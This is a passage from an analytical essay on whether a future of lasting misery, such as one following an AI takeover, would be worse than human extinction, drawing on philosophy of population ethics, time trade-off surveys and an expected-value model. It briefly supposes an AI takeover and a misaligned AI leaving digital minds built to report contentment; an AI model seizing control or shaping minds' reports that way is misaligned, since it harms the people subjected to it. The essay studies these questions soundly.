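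Pain is common in locked-in syndrome too. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 participants reported pain, which affected their quality of life, sleep and thinking. Eighteen of the 25 were receiving treatment, which they described as moderately effective. In the six-year study, patients whose health had declined, including some with new chronic pain, did not report a significantly different quality of life, which is some reason for optimism. But with a sample of 39, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and treated pain is a poor guide to severe pain that nobody tries to relieve.

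The worst EQ-5D profile combines extreme pain and anxiety with problems that people often adapt to at least partly, such as being unable to walk or wash. Outsiders may overestimate how bad those problems are, so the value set's deductions for them may be too large, but that is no reason to reduce the deduction for extreme pain. The disability paradox therefore gives little reason to weight a future that consists mainly of torment as less bad than the public's answers imply.

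In some miserable futures, whoever controls the population might also control what it reports. People under a permanent regime could be too frightened to complain, and designers might build digital minds that always describe themselves as content. If a mind would report contentment whether it was happy or miserable, its report is no evidence of how it feels. Researchers face a milder version of this problem with locked-in patients who depend on a carer to pass on their answers, but can at least ask another carer or use an eye-tracking device.

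A designer could go further and make a mind truly endorse its condition. Whether that would make the mind better off depends on what well-being is, and Adler and colleagues describe three common views. If well-being consists of feelings, the change helps only if it also removes the suffering, since a mind could approve of its life and still be in agony. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, a mind that wants to live in agony might be doing well. On the third view, some things, such as health, are good for a person whatever they feel or want, so a captive mind could be badly off even if it felt no distress and wanted nothing else.

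## Whether "worse than death" means "worse than extinction"

Even if surveys could measure exactly how bad a state is for the people living in it, it would still take an argument to get from "I would rather die than live like that" to "human extinction would be better than everyone living like that". Sotala and Gloor (2017) make this connection by analogy in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. People commonly think that some fates are worse than death for an individual. Similarly, a civilisation might face fates worse than extinction, such as surviving in conditions where most people suffer enormously for most of their lives.

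Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People would rather die than live in a certain state, S.
2. This preference reflects how bad S is for them.
3. A life worse than death is worse than no life at all.
4. If each life is worse than none, a population of such lives is worse than an empty world.
5. So a future in which people live in S is worse than extinction.

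The first premise is true of some people and some states. Sotala and Gloor cite Rubin's survey of hospital patients, although its figures combine answers of "equal to death" and "worse than death". They also point out that several countries allow voluntary euthanasia, and that people in various bad conditions have chosen it. Those people knew their condition firsthand, but they were also the ones who found it unbearable, so their choices don't show that it was worse than death for everyone who had it.

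### What a preference for death shows

Some people's choices between life and death depend on their fear of dying as well as on how bad a state would feel. Sampson and colleagues distinguish being dead, which is a state, from death, which can also mean an event. Someone might think that being dead is no worse than dreamless sleep, yet dread the event so much that they would put up with S. In *Back to the future*, van Nooten, van Exel and colleagues (2016) put time trade-off questions to 1,067 Dutch adults and estimated that a person with extreme fear of death gives up 0.9 fewer years out of ten than an otherwise similar person with none.

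Others stay alive for their families. In the same survey, 16 per cent of respondents had in mind an age they wanted to reach or an event they wanted to see, usually involving children or grandchildren, and they gave up about 0.6 fewer years than the rest. One patient interviewed for *Reporting and valuing one's own health* said that trading years of life for full health would be "very egoistic" for someone with children and grandchildren. Hansen, Stavem and Rand (2021) interviewed 430 people in Norway for *Time trade-off with someone to live for* and found a similar pattern for states worse than death. People with neither a partner nor a child under 18 rated a health state worse than being dead in 22 per cent of their valuations, compared with 15 per cent for the rest.

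These influences are modest, since all the characteristics that van Nooten and colleagues measured explained only 8 per cent of the variation in answers. Fear and family duty also make people hold on to life, so someone who would choose death despite them probably considers S very bad. The wish not to be a burden has the opposite effect, but it matters little for a prisoner or a digital mind that nobody is caring for.

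Ignorance is harder to correct for. Some respondents don't understand the choice. Sampson and colleagues cite a study in which more than 40 per cent didn't realise that a ten-year time trade-off implied a shorter life. Respondents may also misjudge S because they overlook how far people adapt to disability or don't grasp what torture is like. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists as an open question whether torture victims would relive their torture for any amount of good life.

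### Ending a life and never starting one

A person who would rather die than live in S is judging the rest of their life, whereas the third premise concerns their whole life. The philosopher John Broome has done much to distinguish the two. In *Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005), he measures the harm of dying now as the difference between how good a person's life will be overall if they live on and how good it will be if they die.

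Take a woman who has had 70 healthy years and faces five more in S, at a utility of −1. If we add up the years, her life will be worth 65 if she lives on and 70 if she dies now, so S is worse than death for her. But even if she lives on, her life as a whole will be very good, and better than never having lived.

The value of a life may not be the sum of the value of its years. Cullity (2005), reviewing Broome's *Weighing Lives*, gives the example of Nelson Mandela, whose years in prison on Robben Island were bad for him but whose life was arguably better as a whole because he triumphed over them. If the shape of a life matters, a life that ends in misery may be worse than that sum.

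An AI takeover could put everyone now alive in the woman's position, with good years behind them and bad years ahead. Their children and grandchildren might spend their whole lives in S, with no good years to offset the bad ones. The third premise is much more secure for these descendants, and if the regime lasted many generations, people born under it would make up nearly all of those affected.

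Humanity's good past can't make a miserable future better than extinction. Extinction and survival share the same past, so only what comes afterwards can make one better than the other. As Mogensen (2023) explains in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, the question is not whether all of history has been worth it. Likewise, 70 good years don't give a woman a reason to endure five bad ones.

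Someone could reject the comparison with death altogether. Epicurus argued that death generally doesn't harm the person who dies. Broome's chapter *A Life Worth Living* (2004) treats this as the view that continuing to live makes no difference to a person's good, whatever their level of well-being. On this view, no state could be worse than death, not even torture, which is a strong reason to doubt it.

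### The neutral level

Broome uses two zero points. One is the level of well-being at which it is neither better nor worse for a person to go on living, which is roughly the point marked "dead" on the health economists' scale. The other is the *neutral level for adding a life*, the lifetime well-being at which a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the same world without them. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, puts the second level at zero. Bykvist (2007) notes that Broome puts it higher.

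A life can therefore be worth continuing but not worth starting. Suppose the neutral level is 20, the equivalent of 20 healthy years. A person who lives for 70 years at a utility of 0.2 has a lifetime total of 14. They would never be better off dead, but the world would be better if they had never existed. On this view, a future can be worse than extinction even if nobody in it is in a state worse than death.

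Raising the neutral level is meant to soften what Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. With a higher neutral level, the lives in the larger population at least have to be fairly good. But Cullity points out that this creates a problem for lives below the level. In the example above, each life with a total of 14 makes the world worse by 6. A person who spends 70 years at −1.5 has a total of −105 and makes the world worse by 125. Twenty-one of the mediocre lives would together be worse than one life of unbroken misery.

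Many people would reject any single neutral level because they think creating a new person is neither good nor bad in itself, unless that person's life would be terrible or perhaps extremely good. Broome shares this intuition but argues that it can't be right. If adding anyone with a well-being between 0 and 10 left the world exactly as good as before, then adding a person at 10 and adding the same person at 1 would be equally good, although the first is plainly better.

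One reply is that neither the larger nor the smaller population is better, but they aren't equally good either. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out real harms. His example is global warming, which will kill many people and also change how many people ever live. If the change in population is neutral in this way, it may cancel out the badness of the deaths, and global warming will probably count as neutral overall. Likewise, the deaths of everyone alive would be terrible, but the absence of future generations could stop us from calling extinction worse. Broome thinks such results are absurd and concludes that there is at most one neutral level. According to Cullity, he allows that its exact position is vague.

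The zero point also depends on whether being alive has value apart from what happens in a life. *The Neutrality of Life* quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that, with the good and bad elements of experience set aside, what remains is "emphatically positive". If so, a life with somewhat more bad than good in it could still be better than none. But each extra year of life would also have this value, so a person who agreed with Nagel and still preferred death to S would have to think S bad enough to outweigh it.

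### Whether existence can be worse for someone than nonexistence

The third premise faces another objection, which applies even to a life of constant agony. If existing is worse for a person than never existing, then never existing would have been better for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no one for it to be better for. Broome and others conclude that existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing.

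Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reply that the argument's requirement is too strong. "Worse for" relates a person to two possible states of affairs. The relation can hold even if one of those states never comes about, but the person has to exist. In the actual world the miserable person exists, so it can be true that her life is worse for her than nonexistence. It doesn't follow that, if she had never existed, nonexistence would have been better for her. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, also reject the argument, contending that it would imply that no world is better than any other for anyone.

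This dispute matters most to people who also think that an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for someone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz test that combination of views with a choice between two futures. In one, everyone born from now on has an excellent life, and in the other, everyone born from now on has a hellish one. People already alive are unaffected. None of the future people exists in both futures, so neither future is better for any of them. The combination therefore implies that the excellent future isn't better than the hellish one, which is very hard to accept. Broome avoids this result because he doesn't think an outcome must be worse for someone to be worse. He can say that adding a miserable life makes the world worse while denying that it is worse for the person than never existing.

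Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* explores the view that a miserable life is worse for a person than nonexistence, but a happy life isn't better. He imagines an asteroid that kills Addie, who is twenty, and Ziggy, who has just begun to exist. Without the asteroid, both would live to 80. If their lives would have been happy, many people think death is worse for Addie. If their lives would have been miserable, death seems better for Ziggy, because it spares him twenty more years of suffering than it spares her. If we shorten Ziggy's life until he never exists at all, missing a happy life no longer seems bad for him, but escaping a miserable one still seems good.

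Nebel explains this with conditional desires, such as wanting a rotten tooth filled if you will be alive next week. Being alive with the tooth unfilled is worse, in that respect, than not being alive, but being alive with it filled needn't be better. If the goods of life work like this, a life without them is worse than no life, yet nobody misses out on them by never existing. Nebel aims to show how the view could be true, not to prove it. If it is true, the third premise holds for lives spent in S, and extinction deprives possible future people of nothing.

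### From one life to many

If everybody in a future spends their whole life in S, the fourth premise doesn't require weighing happy people against unhappy ones. Every life is bad, so the total is bad whatever the badness weight. Mixed populations are harder because they do require this weighing. Sotala and Gloor use a simple calculation in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, never existing as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. A world is then worse than an empty one if the unhappy people outnumber the happy ones. This leaves out how happy or unhappy they are. A badness weight could supply that, but time trade-off surveys derive their weights from choices in which the same person gets both the good years and the bad ones.

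Two of Mogensen's examples show the difference. In the first, one person's life has two periods. The person could have mild pleasure in both, worth 1 and 1, or great happiness followed by mild suffering, worth 5 and −1. The life with 5 and −1 seems better. In the second example, the same numbers belong to two people. Both could have lives worth 1, or one could have a life worth 5 and the other a life worth −1. Mogensen finds it plausible that the unequal outcome is better here too, but the person at −1 has a life not worth living and gets nothing in return.

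The same happens with badness weights. Suppose ten people each live for 70 years, and a state S has a badness weight of 1.5. If each person spends seven years in S and the rest in full health, everyone has a lifetime total of 52.5. If one person spends all 70 years in S while the other nine stay healthy, that person's total is −105 and the others have 70 each. Both outcomes add up to 525, but only the second contains a life worse than none, so a respondent who accepts the first for themselves hasn't approved the second.

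One argument for treating the two outcomes alike comes from Broome's theory, which implies that, for a fixed group of people, the outcome with greater total well-being is better. Cullity notes questions about whether this leaves enough room for equality and fairness. Prioritarians, who think that benefits matter more the worse off a person is, would rank the second outcome lower. For them, a weight taken from time trade-off is too low to use between people. An answer to a standard gamble comes closer to what they need, because a person who loses the gamble gets no healthy years as compensation. But that person agreed to take the risk, unlike someone who starts life in S.

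### What extinction ends

On a questionnaire, "dead" means that one person's life stops while their family, their country and everything they worked on carry on. Sampson and colleagues point out that giving the state of being dead a value of 0 doesn't mean that the event of death is neutral. Extinction includes about eight billion deaths, many of which might be painful and frightening, and it leaves no survivors to carry anything on.

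Extinction also prevents future people from existing. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If future lives would be good on average, total utilitarianism implies that the deaths of everyone now alive would be only a small part of the loss from extinction. Mogensen reports that other philosophers think humanity is valuable in itself and should be conserved, much as one might want to preserve a language or a great building. He agrees that this could be a reason to favour survival but thinks it is a weaker one than its defenders have claimed.

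How much each of these losses matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. Mogensen borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a bus kills a young woman who has stepped off the kerb without looking. If the alternative is that the bus injured her so badly that she died a few weeks later, she seems to have lost very little. McMahan's solution is to imagine that the bus never hit her. Mogensen suggests comparing extinction, in the same way, with a future in which its cause is absent.

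That comparison shows what preventing extinction would normally achieve. If the only alternative is lifelong misery in S, most of the losses from extinction disappear. Death spares people years that are worse than death, though the way they die may still be terrible and violate their rights. The future people who never exist would have been miserable. Culture and shared projects might still be a loss, but a regime that kept everyone in S could well have ended those already.

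The conclusion follows only if two conditions hold, the first of which is that the misery lasts. Sotala and Gloor distinguish a future in which unhappy people outnumber happy ones at some point from one in which they do so across all the lives that will ever be lived. Ten billion people who spend a century at −1.5 lose the equivalent of 1.5 trillion healthy years. If ten billion people then live in full health for a thousand years, they gain ten trillion. Anyone willing to add up well-being across generations should prefer that whole future to extinction.

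For "worse than death" to mean "worse than extinction", human extinction must also leave a world with no conscious beings. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare distantly related animals. A misaligned AI might leave conscious digital minds behind. Their happiness or suffering counts when we evaluate extinction, and it could change which outcome is worse.

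### A future that divides the views

Imagine a permanent regime that keeps ten million people in each generation. They live tolerably until 50, at a utility of 0.6, and then spend their last 20 years in a labour camp at −1. All of them would rather die than enter the camp, but the regime doesn't let them. The first 50 years add 30 and the camp subtracts 20, so each lifetime totals 10. In a harsher version, people spend all 70 years in the camp, for a total of −70. The table compares both versions with extinction. It excludes the people who were alive when the regime took over and assumes nothing conscious survives extinction.

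| View | Camp from age 50 | Camp from birth | Premise the view rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total utilitarianism** | Extinction is worse | The regime is worse | The third, for lives that also contain enough good years |
| **A neutral level of 15** | The regime is worse | The regime is worse | None in this example |
| **An outcome must be worse for someone, and nobody can be worse off than if they had never existed** | Neither is worse | Neither is worse | The third |
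| **Humanity's survival has great value in itself** | Extinction is worse | Extinction may be worse | The fourth |

In the milder version, the camp is worse than death for every person, but total utilitarians would still rank extinction lower because each life as a whole contains more good than bad. In the harsher version, people spend their whole lives in the camp, and only someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake could still rank extinction lower. Each generation in this version adds suffering equivalent to the loss of 700 million healthy years, so if survival has a fixed value, however large, the suffering of enough generations will outweigh it. To rank extinction lower no matter how many generations live in the camp, someone would have to believe that the value of each new generation's survival at least offsets its suffering, or that no amount of suffering could make extinction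 the better outcome.

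## How people weigh happy lives against miserable ones

A badness weight taken from a time trade-off describes an exchange within one life. Judging a future that contains both flourishing and miserable people requires a different number, the number of happy people needed to make up for one miserable person. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked the public for that number directly. They ran nine experiments with 5,776 Americans, recruited online and paid less than fifty cents each.

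### How many happy people a world needs

In the first experiment, 474 people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants. One group read that some inhabitants are always extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest are always extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. The group then said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for this world to exist than not. The average answer was 76 per cent, or about three happy people for each miserable one.

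The other group read that every inhabitant experiences both states, and said on average that 75 per cent of the time would have to be happy. Participants therefore seemed unconcerned that the people tortured in the first world get nothing in return. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may answer the hard question about a population by imagining a single life with the same mixture of good and bad.

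If a fraction p of the people must be happy, there are p/(1 − p) happy people for each unhappy one. The standard gamble uses the same formula, because a person placed at random in this world would have a chance p of bliss and a chance 1 − p of torture. But a year of bliss is worth more than an ordinary good year. If it were worth five ordinary good years, a ratio of three happy people to one unhappy person would correspond to a badness weight of 15.

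Averaging percentages also hides extreme views. A person who answers 50 per cent wants one happy person for each unhappy one, and a person who answers 99 per cent wants 99. Their average answer is 74.5 per cent, which makes it look as if both want about three. Someone who thinks nothing can make up for torture can answer at most 100 per cent. In the heaven and hell survey on Slate Star Codex, 29 per cent of people gave that answer. If the same share had done so here and everyone else had averaged 65 per cent, the overall mean would still be about 75 per cent.

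### Answers that barely respond to intensity

The second experiment varied how good and how bad the lives were. Its 356 participants saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (feels neither good nor bad) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). Mild happiness was +1 and mild unhappiness was −1, each barely different from neutral. The last column of the table shows the share of happy people at which everyone's points on this scale add up to zero.

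| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share required | Happy people per unhappy person | Share at which the points cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extreme (+100)** | Extreme (−100) | 72% | 2.6 | 50% |
| **Mild (+1)** | Extreme (−100) | 82% | 4.5 | 99% |
| **Mild (+1)** | Mild (−1) | 65% | 1.8 | 50% |
| **Extreme (+100)** | Mild (−1) | 62% | 1.6 | 1% |

The 62 per cent in the last row is the oddest result. Ten people in perfect bliss have 1,000 points between them, enough to outweigh 990 people who feel very slightly worse than neutral, but participants wanted about 620 people in bliss. If we read this as a judgement about amounts, participants gave each point of suffering about 160 times the weight of a point of happiness. The second row implies the opposite. Participants accepted a world in which 180 people suffer the worst agony imaginable as long as the other 820 feel very slightly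 better than neutral, which gives a point of suffering only about a twentieth of the weight of a point of happiness.

The researchers assigned people to the four versions at random, so the groups are very unlikely to have held such different values. A better explanation is that the word "percentage" led people to ask what majority of happy people a decent world should have, start somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and adjust a little for how bad the suffering was. Some may sincerely believe that most people in a good world should be happy, whatever the amounts. That is a reasonable moral view, but it can't be used to calculate a badness weight. Answers varied most in the last version, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, so some participants probably did ask for far fewer people in bliss.

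A ratio above one may mean that people think torture is more intense than falling in love, or that they give suffering more moral weight than happiness of the same intensity. To separate these explanations, Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the good and bad experiences were mild and equally intense, and that the inhabitants would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average share required was still 62 per cent for a population and 60 per cent for a single life, or about 1.5 to one.

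However, the most common answer in this version was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered either 50 or 51, giving happiness and suffering equal weight. The average combines their answers with those of people who gave suffering much more weight. The experiment also covered only mild feelings. A badness weight for torment would have to include both the moral weight and the difference in intensity. If torment were twenty times as intense as the happiness of an ordinary good life, a moral weight of 1.5 would give a badness weight of 30.

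### Whether larger populations are better or worse

An AI catastrophe could affect far more people than have ever lived, so it matters whether people think a miserable future gets worse as its population grows. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between two civilisations that last for millions of years and differ only in size, with one always ten times as large as the other. Everyone in both civilisations was happy in one condition and unhappy in the other. All participants then made the same choices about civilisations whose people have exactly neutral lives. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) through 4 (no preference) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

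| | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Happy lives** | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| **Neutral lives** | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| **Unhappy lives** | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. Their preference for the smaller of two unhappy civilisations grew stronger as the numbers rose. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people are more sensitive to the scale of suffering than of happiness.

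The neutral ratings fell too, which complicates that conclusion. People seem to dislike very large populations whatever the lives in them are like, and several participants mentioned crowding even though the instructions had ruled it out. Subtracting the neutral ratings roughly corrects for this dislike. The preference for more happy people then shrinks from 0.47 to 0.23 points but no longer reverses, and the preference for fewer unhappy people shrinks from 1.61 to 1.16. A general dislike of crowds could therefore explain why the aversion to unhappy populations appeared to grow, but not why it was three to five times as strong as the liking for happy ones.

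An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, found a similar difference. In that survey, 69 per cent of people thought a smaller population was better when everyone's life was bad, but only 46 per cent thought a larger one was better when everyone's life was excellent.

People care about the average as well as the total, sometimes to a surprising degree. In another of the 2022 experiments, participants compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one of a billion people at −50. On average they had no preference, although the second contains 500,000 times as much suffering on the scale they had been given. In a further experiment, participants tended to prefer a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to one with only the 1,000 people at −100, even though the additional people's suffering is close to the worst imaginable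 and adding them improves only the average.

Few people would defend that choice as a principle. When the researchers asked in general terms whether it is good to add unhappy people who are less unhappy than the existing average, participants said it was bad. Participants told to think hard before answering also gave more weight to totals than those told to follow their gut. People who compare a small, dreadful future with a vast and somewhat less dreadful one may therefore overlook most of the suffering in the second unless they are prompted to multiply each person's suffering by the number of people.

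### How the wording moves the ratio

Caviola and colleagues warn that the ratio of happy to unhappy people that respondents give depends heavily on how the question is worded. When respondents give a percentage, the median ratio is between three and four to one. In one pilot study, the researchers instead asked how many times larger the number of extremely happy people would have to be than the number of extremely unhappy people. The two questions are mathematically equivalent, but the median rose to 8.5.

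In another pilot, 172 people imagined a button that would create a new world with ten people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant would press it only if the world had at least 1,000 happy people, or 100 for each person who suffers. This ratio is about thirty times the one in the first experiment, even though "generally suffer" describes something much milder than torture.

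Part of the increase may reflect a real moral distinction, since someone can think a world is good on balance and still refuse to create the people who would suffer in it. An even smaller pilot from 2001, by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, suggests how strong that reluctance can be. They asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of equally intense pleasure. All refused, and all but one said no number of people feeling pleasure would change their mind.

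The question about the value of a world is more relevant to deciding which of two futures is worse, because it leaves out the guilt of having caused that world. But guilt doesn't explain the difference between 3 and 8.5, so the wording changes even answers about value alone by a factor of almost three.

The asymmetry between happiness and suffering can disappear. Caviola and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), how a world would change if it gained one person. In a version with 369 participants, adding a person in bliss to an empty world scored 5.64, or 1.64 points above the midpoint, and adding a person in extreme misery scored 2.38, or 1.62 points below it. The results were also roughly symmetrical for a world that already held ten billion people. But in a pilot with 101 people, where a "magical machine" created the new person, creating a happy person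 scored 4.4, just above neutral, and creating an unhappy one scored 1.4, close to the worst possible rating.

The philosopher William MacAskill has cited the symmetrical result as a sign that people value new happy lives as much as they deplore new unhappy ones. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* replies that he relies on one question and leaves out the others, in which people wanted considerably more happiness than suffering. A rating scale is in any case a poor tool for this purpose, because a participant who calls one change "better" and another "worse" may think the second is ten times as important, and the scale would not record that difference.

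These ratings count against the view that extinction deprives possible future people of nothing. If the public held that view, adding a happy person should have scored about 4. In another survey by Spears, nearly 75 per cent of people said that a couple deciding whether to have a child should consider the prospects of both a happy life and a miserable one. Only 15 per cent thought that the prospect of misery alone was relevant.

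### What the reviewers objected to

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two specialists assess the 2022 experiments. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, was favourable overall but noticed that some of the results seem to contradict each other. He offers an explanation that would remove the asymmetry. Suppose a person thinks that a world with between 25 and 75 per cent happy people is neither good nor bad. This person would say that the world becomes good when 75 per cent of people are happy and bad when 75 per cent are unhappy. They treat happiness and suffering exactly alike, but would appear to give suffering three times the weight if researchers asked only when the world becomes good, as they did in the 2022 experiments.

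Asking half the participants the reversed question would test this idea cheaply. Reinstein, who summarised both reviews, looked for follow-up studies and found none. He would also like to see the medians and spread of the answers, and the survey repeated in other countries.

The other reviewer, who is anonymous, argues in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) that the experiments force people into a utilitarian framework that leaves out much of what makes a life go well. Several experiments excluded people who rejected the assumptions. In one, 67 of the 613 recruits did not accept that lives below zero on the happiness scale are not worth living. They may have misread the scale, or they may have believed that an unhappy life can be worth living for other reasons. The second view is a serious position and bears directly on where the zero point lies. The results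 followed the same pattern when the researchers put the excluded people back in.

The anonymous reviewer also wonders whether some answers were close to random. In one experiment, participants compared 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 people at +40. Both populations total 240,000 points, but only 47 per cent of participants recognised that the totals were equal, and at most about a third could calculate them. Again, preferences looked the same among those who got the sums right, so arithmetic errors don't explain that result.

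Averaging conflicting moral positions may produce a position that nobody holds, and this criticism is harder to answer. A headline such as "people think suffering is one and a half times as bad" describes neither the participants who gave happiness and suffering equal weight nor those who gave suffering far more.

### Refusing any amount of happiness

Some people would not accept extreme suffering in exchange for any amount of happiness. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, asked 99 people on a website for paid online tasks to imagine that they were at the end of their lives and could gain some number of happy, youthful and interesting years if they first agreed to burn in flames for one minute. About 45 per cent said they would refuse however many years he offered.

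That is far higher than the refusal rate in the time trade-off interviews about the worst EQ-5D-3L profile, where 3 to 5 per cent of people wouldn't accept any terms. This supports the suspicion that the EQ-5D doesn't cover the worst kinds of pain. But a sample of 99 paid online workers can't establish how common refusal is among the general public. It is also doubtful that all 45 per cent meant it literally. Many people drive for pleasure, which carries a tiny risk of burning to death, and someone who thought that no amount of happiness could justify a minute in flames would have reason not to. Some respondents may have refused because they found the scene too horrible to bargain over.

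The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, ran a much larger poll alongside a book about AI by the physicist Max Tegmark. One question was what a future civilisation should strive for. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports that roughly a third of the first 14,866 respondents chose minimising suffering, more than chose any other goal.

Anyone could fill in the form, so its respondents were mostly people who had come across the book or the website and cared enough to answer. The size of the sample doesn't correct for this self-selection. Respondents also didn't have to say what they would sacrifice for the goal they chose. Someone who wants civilisation to minimise suffering may be picturing a flourishing world without disease or war, and may be appalled by the idea that an empty world would do as well.

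### How bad people think extinction is

The comparison also depends on how bad people consider extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In an initial study of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad.

The main studies used a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit. It has three possible outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the gap between the first and second outcomes is greater than the gap between the second and third. Someone who cares mainly about the victims will say the first gap is greater, since it contains four times as many deaths. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future will say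 the second, because survivors can rebuild. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second gap as finding extinction *uniquely* bad. The table shows how large that group was under different descriptions.

| Description of the outcomes | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **No further information** | 23% | 19% |
| **The victims are zebras** | 44% | 35% |
| **People become sterile instead of dying** | 47% | 29% |
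| **A reminder that survivors could have a long future** | 50% | 39% |
| **Survivors go on to a very long and far better future** | 77% | 67% |

When people are told nothing about the future, most focus on the deaths. More people find extinction uniquely bad when the description makes the immediate harm less vivid, and the increase is largest when survival leads to a utopia. Among participants who had made reducing existential risk their most important cause, 24 of the 28 who gave the usual ranking in the plain condition found extinction uniquely bad without that prompt.

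The researchers did not test a version in which the survivors go on to live in misery, but their results suggest what would happen if they had. In the initial study, the better people expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. If people judge extinction by the future it destroys, it should seem less bad when that future is wretched. We can only guess how much less bad it would seem, and whether most people would come to prefer extinction.

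In *The psychology of existential risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), an article about these results, Schubert notes that ordinary people's views on how bad extinction is "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people haven't thought much about it. Their views on how much priority to give it look firmer. In the five studies behind *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, 2,147 people in the United States and China supported spending far more on preventing extinction, but regarded it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and thought the chance would have to be about 30 per cent for prevention to deserve the very highest priority, and arguments did little to change these judgements.

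People also seem to value humanity's survival apart from the happiness it makes possible. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people prefer a longer-lasting humanity with fewer people alive at once, such as a million at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter-lived one with more. But Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a project on public attitudes to extinction, starts from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it.

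The percentage questions in the 2022 experiments come closest to comparing misery with extinction, because participants had to say when a world is better than no world. Taken at face value, the answers imply that the average participant would prefer no world to one in which more than about a quarter of people live in torment and the rest in bliss. But someone could prefer that such a world never exist and still object to extinction, which involves deaths and the end of a world that already exists.

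However, when Caviola and colleagues asked participants for the ideal size of a civilisation in which everyone is unhappy, the median answer was 100 people, not zero. They suggest that participants may have wanted humanity to continue even if everyone was unhappy. Asking for an ideal size may also have led participants to assume that the civilisation had to exist.

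## Calculating which risk comes first

Surveys have produced badness weights from below 0.6 to 100, and some people refuse to name one. These differences may change which risk deserves more effort, depending on how likely each future is. A model with three outcomes is enough to show when they do.

### A model with three outcomes

Suppose the future will be good, miserable or empty. A good future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. A miserable future with the same population as the good one is worth −w, where w is the badness weight. If r is the chance that the future is miserable given that humanity survives, the expected value of survival is

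V = (1 − r) − rw = 1 − r(1 + w).

If r is 1 per cent and w is 3, for example, V is 0.99 − 0.03, or 0.96.

The model adds up lives without regard to how well-being is distributed among them. It also leaves out the deaths of people alive today, which matter less to the total the larger the future would have been. Within those limits, it puts a value on three changes:

- Preventing extinction gains V for each unit of probability, because the survivors then face the usual chance of misery.
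- Turning a miserable future into a good one gains 1 + w.
- Turning a miserable future into extinction gains w.

The list includes exchanging misery for extinction to show how much of the gain from preventing misery comes from the absence of suffering and how much comes from the good future that replaces it. The absence of suffering accounts for 36 per cent of the gain if w is 0.567 and 99 per cent if w is 100.

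Cutting the chance of misery by one percentage point is always worth more than cutting the chance of extinction by one point, because 1 + w is more than 1 and V is at most 1. So someone who puts extinction first must believe that there is more extinction risk to remove, or that it is easier to remove.

Survival stops being worth having when V falls to 0, which happens when w = (1 − r)/r. This weight is 99 if 1 per cent of surviving futures are miserable, 9 if 10 per cent are, and 1 if half are.

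Composite time trade-off, the method behind the newest British values, can't record a utility below −1, so it can't produce a w above 1. With w at or below 1, V is above 0 whenever misery is less likely than a good future. An analyst who relied on this method would conclude that survival is worth having at any such r, even if respondents thought the state was far worse than the method could record.

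Preventing misery can deserve priority over preventing extinction even when survival is still worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a 0.1 per cent chance of misery and an 89.9 per cent chance of a good future. Removing the risk of extinction gains 0.1 × V, and turning all the misery into good futures gains 0.001 × (1 + w). These gains are equal when w is 89. Survival remains worth having until w reaches 899, so someone who sets w between 89 and 899 should be glad if humanity survives but still put preventing misery first.

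In general, if e is the chance of extinction and m the chance of misery, removing either risk is worth the same when the weight w = e(1 − e)/m − 1. This break-even weight is very sensitive to m. It would drop from 89 to 8 if the chance of misery were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

### Three weights from the surveys

The table applies three weights to the illustrative chances of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The weight of 0.567 comes from the new UK value set, 3 from the American survey about a world of bliss and torture, and 100 from the pilot study in which people could press a button to create a new world.

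| Badness weight (w) | Value of survival (V) | Gain from removing the extinction risk | Gain from removing the risk of misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.567** | 0.998 | 0.0998 | 0.0016 |
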